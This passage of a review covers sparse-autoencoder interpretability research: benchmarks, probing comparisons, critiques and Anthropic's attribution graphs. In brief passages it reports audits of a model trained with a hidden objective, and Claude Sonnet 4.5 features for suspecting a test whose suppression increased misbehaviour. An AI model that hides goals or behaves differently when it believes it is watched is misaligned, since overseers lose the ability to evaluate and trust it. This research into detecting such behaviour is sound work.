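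However, this duplication took place within a fairly small group of researchers. Nanda co-authored the papers on four of the five designs, all except TopK. The gated and JumpReLU papers share most of their authors, so some of the overlap was one team improving its own work. Researchers outside this group produced many more designs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 variants and omits Matryoshka.

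### Whether better reconstruction made SAEs more useful

Most new designs were meant to reconstruct activations more accurately with the same number of active entries. Researchers knew this goal was imperfect, because an SAE with unlimited entries could reconstruct every activation perfectly without explaining anything, by giving each one its own entry.

The gated SAE paper contained an early warning that halving the number of active entries made little or no difference to how well people could understand them. The researchers and their colleagues rated 342 entries as interpretable, uninterpretable or in between, mostly without knowing which type of SAE each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, gated entries scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

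Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, made the first broad comparison. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures, of which reconstruction was only one. Some of the others were:

- Sparse probing: how well can a classifier detect a known concept, such as a person's profession, from very few entries?
- RAVEL: can a researcher change one fact without affecting related ones, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French?
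- Spurious correlation removal: if a classifier has wrongly learned to use gender to predict profession, does deleting a few entries correct it?
- Targeted probe perturbation: does deleting the entries for one concept leave classifiers for other concepts unharmed?

Karvonen and colleagues concluded that better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better practical performance. The clearest example was Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstructed activations slightly worse than competing designs but did best on five of the eight measures. Their lead grew with dictionary size. These results only compare SAEs with one another, and simpler methods beat all of them on several of the tasks.

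The benchmark turned out to be less reliable than people had assumed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), a co-author of *SAEBench*, audited six of its measures by repeating tests on the same SAE, tracking scores during training, and using artificial data with known features. Chanin recommended abandoning the last two measures on the list above because they performed badly. When the test deleted 500 entries, both gave lower scores to SAEs that had trained for longer.

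Those two measures account for two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs. A third, sparse probing with a single entry, was so noisy that score differences below about 0.035 didn't mean much. RAVEL's overall score was more reliable, and Chanin did not audit the measure of absorption, the defect that Matryoshka SAEs were designed to fix. Matryoshka SAEs probably do have an advantage, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears from their wins on five of the eight measures.

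The benchmark was close to useless for comparing small changes in design. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the versions from chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different version did best in each of the three rounds of training. The scores agreed with one another much better when the SAEs were of very different types. A researcher who published a minor variant based on one run could easily have been reporting noise.

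### How participants saw the rush

Templeton and colleagues wrote that scaling SAEs had been "a major priority" for Anthropic's interpretability team since October 2023. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study their basic science. Its update that month included attempts to repeat Anthropic's latest training tricks. One of them, a way to revive dead entries, did worse than the older method until the team modified it. The team adopted only one of the tricks Anthropic had listed in February. Two of the field's best-funded groups were thus testing the same small adjustments, although the second group found that most of them were not worth adopting.

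Researchers who were enthusiastic about SAEs often had doubts about them too. Lieberum and colleagues saw an "urgent need for further research" on SAEs but also called them "an immature technique" and said there was no agreed way to measure their quality. In the same month, their co-author Lewis Smith published a post titled "The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong", which became one of the most upvoted in LessWrong's index. People continued to take up SAE research even though these doubts were public when interest was at its height.

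It made sense to concentrate on SAEs at first because Anthropic had already tried the main alternatives. Bricken and colleagues had spent a long time on models designed to have no superposition, and concluded that even if these worked as intended, their neurons could still have more than one meaning. In their example, a single neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, A's and B's when the neuron is on and C's and D's when it is off, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even without superposition.

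Bricken and colleagues also tried several older dictionary-learning algorithms. These were harder to run on billions of activations, and the researchers worried that the algorithms were so powerful that they might find features the model itself could not use. An SAE is less likely to do this because its encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own layers.

The size of the task was another reason. Nobody could know whether SAEs would work on a commercial model without building very large ones, and scattered small projects could not have managed the engineering. Dead entries wasted most of the computing power, and reducing them from 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary to 7% in OpenAI's was real progress. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped* still calls SAEs "humanity's best attempt to date" at finding a model's concepts, although they had not helped its author's own research.

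These arguments support the large projects of 2023 and 2024 better than the stream of new designs. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they could not find a satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working, and asked for better measures. The first version of *SAEBench* came out fourteen months later, after four of the five designs in the table had been published.

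## Negative results on sparse autoencoders and what followed

By the end of 2024, researchers could rank SAEs against one another, but few had checked whether an SAE could do anything useful that a simpler method could not.

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, had already tried to quantify this gap. On 5 May 2024, before Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper listed ten things that the company's next SAE paper might do and gave each a probability. Three were demonstrations that Casper considered likely (99%, 95% and 80%), such as showing features that look meaningful to a reader. The other seven would have been stronger evidence of usefulness, such as removing a harmful behaviour as well as standard retraining methods do, and Casper gave each of them at most 25%. After the paper appeared on 21 May, Casper judged that it had done only the three likely things. The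 ten probabilities add up to 3.74, so the paper scored 3 − 3.74 = −0.74 against Casper's expectations. A low score can mean only that nobody attempted the harder tests. Over the following winter, several groups started comparing SAEs with simpler methods.

### Probing on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues published the broadest comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, in February 2025. They tested whether SAEs help people train better probes, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and SAEs from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection.

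An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation vector, but the SAE probes could use only the 16 or 128 dictionary entries whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. If those entries represent real concepts, the probe is less likely to fit an accidental pattern. This should help most when the training data are poor, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested four difficult conditions.

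- Scarce data: the probes had between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Unbalanced data: "yes" examples made up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the total.
- Wrong labels: the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- Changed data: in eight tasks the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language or naming cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

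Kantamneni and colleagues compared the SAE probes with five baselines: logistic regression (the usual way to train a linear probe), logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest-neighbour classification, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They measured how adding SAE probes to the options changed the practitioner's score on the new data. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

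With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Validation data are misleading when the labels are wrong or the test data differ from the training data, so for those two conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

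In one failure, a dictionary entry for the phrase "living room" identified it almost perfectly in English text, with an AUC of 0.99. Its AUC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French, because the entry did not respond to the French phrase at all. It evidently represented some English words rather than the idea of a living room.

Kantamneni and Engels had been much more hopeful a few months earlier. After a two-week project on about 60 datasets, they wrote in a forum post that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. They also noted that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when there was little training data. A count of wins doesn't reflect the size of those losses, and a practitioner has to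 choose a method before seeing the test results. After accounting for this in the paper, they reversed their recommendation.

The paper also explains how a weak baseline can make SAEs look good. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each entry's highest strength anywhere in the text instead of its strength on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, so most of the apparent benefit had come from looking at more of the text.

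SAEs did better at finding faults in datasets. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or not. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, their verdicts differed from 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the feature beat logistic regression by a wide margin. But logistic regression could also identify suspicious labels, and it found another fault that an SAE had exposed, in a dataset of human and AI writing where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop.

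The experiment covered 113 tasks and had a rule against choosing methods after the fact, so it is strong evidence that these SAEs add little for someone who already knows what to detect and has labelled examples of it. It is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs help find things that nobody was looking for. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argued that even an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every entry, might be outperformed on these tasks and still be extremely valuable for analysing circuits. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly conceded that a model's true features might give only a mild advantage in training probes. In the abstract of their paper, which appeared at ICML 2025, they wrote that they could not rule out SAEs being useful for other tasks.

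### What Google DeepMind's team tested and what it deprioritised

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published results on a single, more realistic task, detecting users who want help with something harmful. Two of the team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the paper on 113 datasets, so the two results are not fully independent. But both researchers had helped design popular SAEs and had good reason to hope that SAEs would do well.

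The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks, text intended to trick a model into complying. They also made harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The unfamiliar test data came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and ways of making requests innocent that the probes had not been trained on. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

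A plain linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. With about 20 entries, an SAE probe did well on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

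Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstruction had apparently lost details that a probe needs to generalise.

The experiment doesn't show why. "Harmful intent" might not be a basic concept for the model, in which case the SAE could be working properly while the linear probe picks up a mixture of many concepts. Or it might be a basic concept that the SAE failed to learn. The team also admitted that it was no longer sure even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

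The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs because they had helped to clean the data, which benefited the linear probes too. In an early version of the data, one of the best SAE features for separating the two classes responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by checking punctuation. Smith and colleagues fixed such faults before the final comparison.

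The team deprioritised research on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. It called the probing results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had also found that SAEs performed disappointingly at removing dangerous knowledge and at steering, and the successes that had been tested against proper baselines mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

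Smith and colleagues named three subjects they meant to explore instead of SAEs: how a model changes between two stages of training, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. All three are interpretability research, so the people who have retold this as Google DeepMind giving up on interpretability are wrong. Smith and colleagues also still considered future work on SAEs valuable, provided it concentrated on the causes of failure and not on further small gains in reconstruction. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* makes a milder version of the mistake by saying that the team was stopping work on SAEs and switching to probes, but Google released Gemma Scope 2 later that year. The team's broader change of strategy in December 2025 was a separate decision.

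Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the probing experiment could not support conclusions about SAEs in particular. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. In Marks's view, a fairer test would let a person read the descriptions of the SAE's entries and choose which ones to exclude from the probe, because that makes use of human understanding. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score for the SAE probe would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implied the SAE had not found the right concepts.

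Marks also argued that when a method that involves no interpretability beats an SAE, people should think less of interpretability as a whole, since the task evidently didn't need interpretability. Marks counted a linear probe among these methods if people use it only as a classifier and never study the direction it finds. If Marks is right, switching from SAEs to another interpretability method would not by itself solve the problem that Smith and colleagues found. Marks still agreed that people who had expected SAEs to produce a complete and accurate inventory of a model's features should now expect much less.

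### Random models, different seeds and known features

Other researchers examined whether SAEs find real features at all. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size. A language model then described what each of 100 dictionary entries responded to. To score each description, the language model used it to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the entry.

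In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when every occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector, so the high scores were not merely the result of an easy test. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an SAE can find entries that respond to one particular word, and these are easy to describe.

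Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the standard scores missed. In trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few words. The gap in scores was also wider for the smallest models, and earlier work on a one-layer language model and on chess-playing models had found clear differences between trained and random networks. A high average score doesn't prove that an SAE has found something the model learned, but the study leaves open the possibility that SAEs find more in a trained model than in a random one. Heap and colleagues seem to have moved towards this narrower reading. Their first version was titled "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", but in the version they published at ICLR 2026 they blame the metrics.

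Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to make partners as similar as possible overall. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 30% of about 131,000 entries were shared in Llama 3 8B, and 42% of about 33,000 in Pythia 160M.

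More training runs helped only a little. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched entries still made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

The instability depends partly on the SAE's design. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of entries matched in smaller SAEs with an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this older type was more consistent than TopK. The share of matching entries fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. The result is strong evidence against the hope that one SAE can list all of a model's features, because a second run would produce a rather different list. It is weaker evidence that any single entry isn't a real feature, since two dictionaries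 can each contain real features and leave out different ones. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives one useful way, among several, of dividing up activations.

Neither study could check an SAE against a correct answer. Korznikov and colleagues did so in February 2026 using artificial activations. They made 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them for each example. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 entries and the correct average number of active entries, two settings that nobody would know for a real model.

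In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. The reconstructions from all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the 3,200 true features, almost all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

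Conjecture's 2022 test, in which an SAE recovered nearly all the features, was easier because it had only twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many, which is closer to the size of real dictionaries. The percentages also depend on the set-up. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another synthetic experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 entries at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Real features also tend to occur together, and the artificial ones did not. Korznikov and colleagues' experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct its input well while recovering very few of the features, but it can't be used to estimate what percentage of Gemma's or Claude's features an SAE has found.

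Korznikov and colleagues then compared normal SAEs on real models with SAEs that they had partly prevented from learning. Their strongest baseline gave each entry a random starting direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or more during training. It scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, against 0.90 for a normal SAE; 0.69 on probing with a single entry, against 0.72; and 0.73 on targeted editing of facts, against 0.72. The probing gap is smaller than the 0.035 difference that Chanin later considered too small to mean much.

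This baseline is less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the entry can move to

0.8r + 0.6u,

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. The activations of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large almost any feature is nearly at right angles to r. An entry can therefore move from almost no resemblance to a feature (typically about 0.02) to a fairly strong one without breaking the rule.

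When either the encoder or the decoder was completely frozen at random values, explained variance fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, and scores for editing facts fell from around 0.73 to around 0.6, so learning clearly contributes something. But the scores stayed high enough that they should worry people who rely on these benchmarks. About 30% of entries with a frozen random encoder had descriptions that were right more than 70% of the time, and with a frozen random decoder, single-entry probing matched a normal SAE at one sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues presented their findings as criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

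### The case that the field overcorrected

*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* is the fullest defence of continued work on SAEs. Adrià Garriga-Alonso wrote it after meeting people who said SAEs don't work and implied that everyone should move on, which Garriga-Alonso considered an overcorrection by people who had expected too much in 2024. Many dictionary entries are uninterpretable, but a good portion make sense, and some predict simple properties well, such as whether a word starts with A. Garriga-Alonso argued that the experiment with random models mainly shows that automatic descriptions are still poor, and that they should improve as language models do.

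Garriga-Alonso also answered the complaint that SAEs lose too much information. Researchers who trace circuits through an SAE can add whatever it fails to reconstruct as a separate "error" component. If that component has little influence on the behaviour, the features probably explain the behaviour well. Otherwise, the researcher at least knows that something is missing. The essay suggests several ways to improve SAEs, such as using earlier words in the text to help choose the active entries, or finding a better theory of how models represent concepts.

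The essay's weakest step is its claim that finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights instead. Even if the claim were true, the best available method might not be good enough to be worth improving. The essay is more convincing as a reply to the blanket statement that SAEs don't work. Garriga-Alonso also acted on its argument, co-writing at least three papers with Chanin in 2025 and 2026 on how to test SAEs and why they learn the wrong features.

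Some of the poor steering results came from a bad choice of features. Early in 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and others found that simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied in May that researchers had been choosing features that respond to a concept in the input, but that these features often do little to make the model talk about it. Leaving out features with little effect on the output improved steering by a factor of two to three and made it competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

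Choosing well doesn't always make SAEs the better option. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a particular language. The score combined whether answers were in the right language with whether they stayed relevant. Adding the average difference between activations for two languages scored 84.5, while doing the same with SAE entries scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap, but someone who has examples of each language has little reason to start with an SAE.

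SAEs have a better case when people don't know in advance what to look for. Smith and colleagues were not looking for question marks, and a researcher who trained only a linear probe might never have noticed them. Because this use is about studying the data rather than the model, a researcher can analyse a dataset with any open model that already has SAEs. By 2026, Kenny Peng and four others had recommended using SAEs "to discover unknowns" in the title of an ICML position paper, and another group was using SAE features to find the topics in collections of text. For this use, the alternatives to SAEs are other exploratory methods. Kantamneni and colleagues matched some SAE discoveries by running a linear probe over 2.8 million words and word-pieces of ordinary text and reading what activated it most. They pointed out, however, that this method finds only the single most relevant pattern,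 while an SAE can separate several.

Researchers have also used SAEs to audit models. In March 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic described a game in which they gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of SAEs. But Marks later pointed out that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline, and concluded that the task was easier without interpretability than people had realised. That baseline requires access to the training data, which outside auditors usually don't have.

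### Papers and laboratories after March 2025

Papers on SAEs did not become rarer after the March 2025 announcement. Lamsiyah and colleagues surveyed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing up to 12 October 2026. Only one dates from 2023. The table shows the others by main topic.

| Main topic | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 12 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary design | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Methods for studying features | 4 | 13 | 16 |
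| Circuits and reasoning | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Safety and alignment | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Knowledge and retrieval | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Linguistic structure | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Text analysis | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Speech and images | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 18 | 53 | 66 |

The survey warns against reading these numbers as a growth curve. It includes only a selection of studies and dates each one by the version it cites, so a 2024 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025. For instance, the random-model study first appeared in January 2025, but the survey cites it as a 2026 paper. Some of the apparent growth therefore reflects work that people had started or finished before Google DeepMind's announcement. The count also includes papers that criticise SAEs.

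A large fall would probably still be visible, and there is no sign of one. With more than two months left in the year, the 2026 total was already 25% above the 2025 total. Conference proceedings have been growing by about 30% a year, so SAE research may have done little more than keep its share. The subject matter changed more clearly. Ten of the thirteen additional papers in 2026 are about speech and images, while the number on dictionary design had stopped growing.

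Many of the new papers apply SAEs to new questions as an established tool. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used a fixed SAE to follow how a model changes during training, and in September still described SAEs as one of the field's central techniques. New designs also continued to appear, including *Shaped SAEs* (2026) in October. In the November survey by Barez and colleagues, SAEs take up about nine of the 22 pages on extracting features, but around four of those nine are about their failures.

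Confidence in SAEs among leading researchers fell abruptly in March 2025, but the number of papers did not. Even the sceptics kept publishing. Nanda, who signed the DeepMind report, also co-authored many SAE papers from 2025. Some of these were probably under way before the announcement, and others fit its advice to study what SAEs get wrong. Researchers in language processing, speech and medical imaging had often come to SAEs later, and many wanted a convenient tool for their own subject rather than a complete account of a model. They therefore had less reason to stop when SAEs failed to provide such an account.

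The large companies' published uses are similarly practical. In June 2025, OpenAI researchers used an SAE to study why training GPT-4o on harmful advice in a narrow area made it behave badly in general. They compared the model's features before and after the training and found one for a "toxic persona" that largely controlled the effect. In September, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described a search for SAE features that had grown stronger during training. Several represented a suspicion that the situation was fake or a test, and suppressing such representations made the model misbehave more often in some evaluations. In both cases, the researchers used the SAE to find possible causes they had not specified in advance, then changed the model's activations to check whether these affected its behavior.

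## Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which had tested whether learned features make better classifiers, cut back its SAE research. The same month, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used learned features to trace the steps by which a model arrives at its next word. The paper shows these steps in an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

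### From transcoders to a graph

Circuits are hard to build from SAE features. An SAE describes a model's activations at one point, and there is usually an MLP layer between two such points. Because the layer is nonlinear, it is hard to say how much one feature contributes to another. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can replace the layer's calculation.

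Dunefsky and others had already traced graphs through transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues kept the core of that procedure but used cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features read from one layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ) and ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k,

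where E_ℓ is the encoder for layer ℓ and D_{k→ℓ} is the decoder from layer k to layer ℓ. An ordinary transcoder has only one decoder per layer. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which "Copenhagen" features merely activated more "Copenhagen" features, and the CLT reduced it to features in a single layer.

The full procedure has seven steps.

1. Train the CLT. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model at the time, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.
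2. Choose a prompt and replace the MLP layers with CLT features. Hold the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head reads from, at the values they had in the original model.
3. Wherever the CLT's prediction differs from the real layer's output, add the difference as an "error node". The outputs now match the original model's exactly on this prompt.
4. Calculate the influence of each feature s on each later feature t. This is a_s × w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is the combined weight of all the direct paths from s to t. With attention fixed, these contributions simply add up.
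5. Prune the graph, which can have millions of connections even for a short prompt.
6. Group related features by hand into "supernodes".
7. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Pruning has to account for indirect influence. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 1.2 from Texas features, 0.6 from features about capitals and 0.2 from an error node. Their shares of the total are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the Texas features get 80% of their own input from "Dallas", then 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the influence on "Austin" comes from "Dallas" by way of Texas. With all such shares in a matrix A, the influence along paths of every length is

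A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Ameisen and colleagues kept the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically left a tenth of the nodes and one connection in 500.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), published the same day, 27 March, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its first example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence.

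The graph showed a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, "Dallas" features activated Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activated features that make the model say the name of a capital. The Texas features and the say-a-capital features then activated features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model.

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the ones for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals.
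- Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.
- Running the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" gave the researchers a set of California features. When they put these into the Dallas prompt in place of the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the best evidence because it changed the answer to the specific word that the two-step explanation predicts. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects. They gave most weight to changes in the model's answer because some of the measurements inside the model are weaker evidence. The procedure holds the earlier layers at values that automatically agree with the graph.

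The researchers also studied a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and changing those features at that point changed the rhyme. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement by the people who developed the method, and their published examples come from that quarter.

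Some of the failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Researchers had explained this step with induction heads in 2021, so Ameisen and colleagues conceded that their method could be seen as a regression in this case. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also left out how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer. They wrote that in many cases the missing account of attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

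Error nodes cause other failures because they influence later features but have no inputs of their own, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In one test, Claude refused a misspelled, erratically capitalized request for malware. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, which made it impossible to trace why the model had refused.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, although these can matter. For example, Claude has features for declining to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. The researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" to find this mechanism.

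Transcoders also share known faults with SAEs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, only features that each covered some of the contexts. A larger CLT leaves less unexplained but splits concepts into narrower features, so researchers have to do more grouping by hand. Ameisen and colleagues also warned that this splitting can lead to feature absorption, as in SAEs.

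Even a CLT that predicts every layer's output perfectly might calculate it differently from the model. In tests on the original model, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in the model and in its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew greatly over further layers. The researchers usually tested whole groups of features at the layer where the effect is largest, which is therefore a fairly lenient check.

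### Public tools and replications

Two months after the papers, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (29 May 2025) announced the release of a free library for open models and an interactive website hosted by Neuronpedia. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project. A joint report known as the Circuits Research Landscape followed on 6 August, a little over four months after the papers. Its authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia.

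By then, three implementations existed besides Anthropic's original code, according to the joint report on Neuronpedia. The fellows' library worked with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, EleutherAI had released a separate library, and Goodfire had built its own version to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. The first open replication of SAEs had taken only 19 days.

The replications broadly confirmed that the method produces sensible graphs, with some missing or uninterpretable parts. Goodfire also concluded that CLTs can find interesting structure with little human guidance, but saw hints that they divide a mechanism differently from other methods. The replications were not fully independent, because the fellows worked under Anthropic's programme and Anthropic researchers helped write the joint report. The other groups also used much smaller models than Claude 3.5 Haiku and often found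 less interesting behaviour in them.

The groups agreed that CLTs generally work better than ordinary transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though they wrote in the joint report that the difference was not dramatic. They compared designs by replacement score, the share of influence on the output that a graph traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes. Better imitation of the model did not always raise this score. In one GPT-2 experiment, training the transcoders further reduced the divergence between the replacement's predictions and the model's from 0.33 to 0.20, but also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

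Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs performed significantly worse when trained on unshuffled tokens. In the joint report, leaving out the shuffling made training less stable but hardly affected the final result. This matters to small groups because full shuffling requires storing the activations in advance, which takes more than 130 terabytes for a billion tokens and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

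A deeper problem is that a graph for a single sum can be correct about that sum and still miss the model's general method of addition. In the graph for 36 + 59, some of Claude's features estimate the size of the answer while others compute its last digit. One feature represents the combination of a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, as if the model had a lookup table. But Kantamneni and Tegmark had found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry. Ameisen and colleagues thought the two accounts were largely compatible. The joint report was more critical and said that transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures, because their training preserves information but not geometry.

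### Raw neurons as a baseline

A simpler alternative is to trace influence between the model's own neurons, which requires no transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons on measures such as how interpretable the units were and how well they reproduced the model's output. The researchers still expected graphs of neurons to yield plenty of insights.

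Later research found that MLP neurons can describe a model's behaviour about as sparsely as SAE features can. Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing them changed the answer. The two sets of tests used different models and different ways of choosing neurons, so they do not establish whether neurons or SAE features are better in general. But they suggest that much of what people learned from attribution graphs came from tracing influence on one prompt, and that people could have learned some of it without training millions of features.

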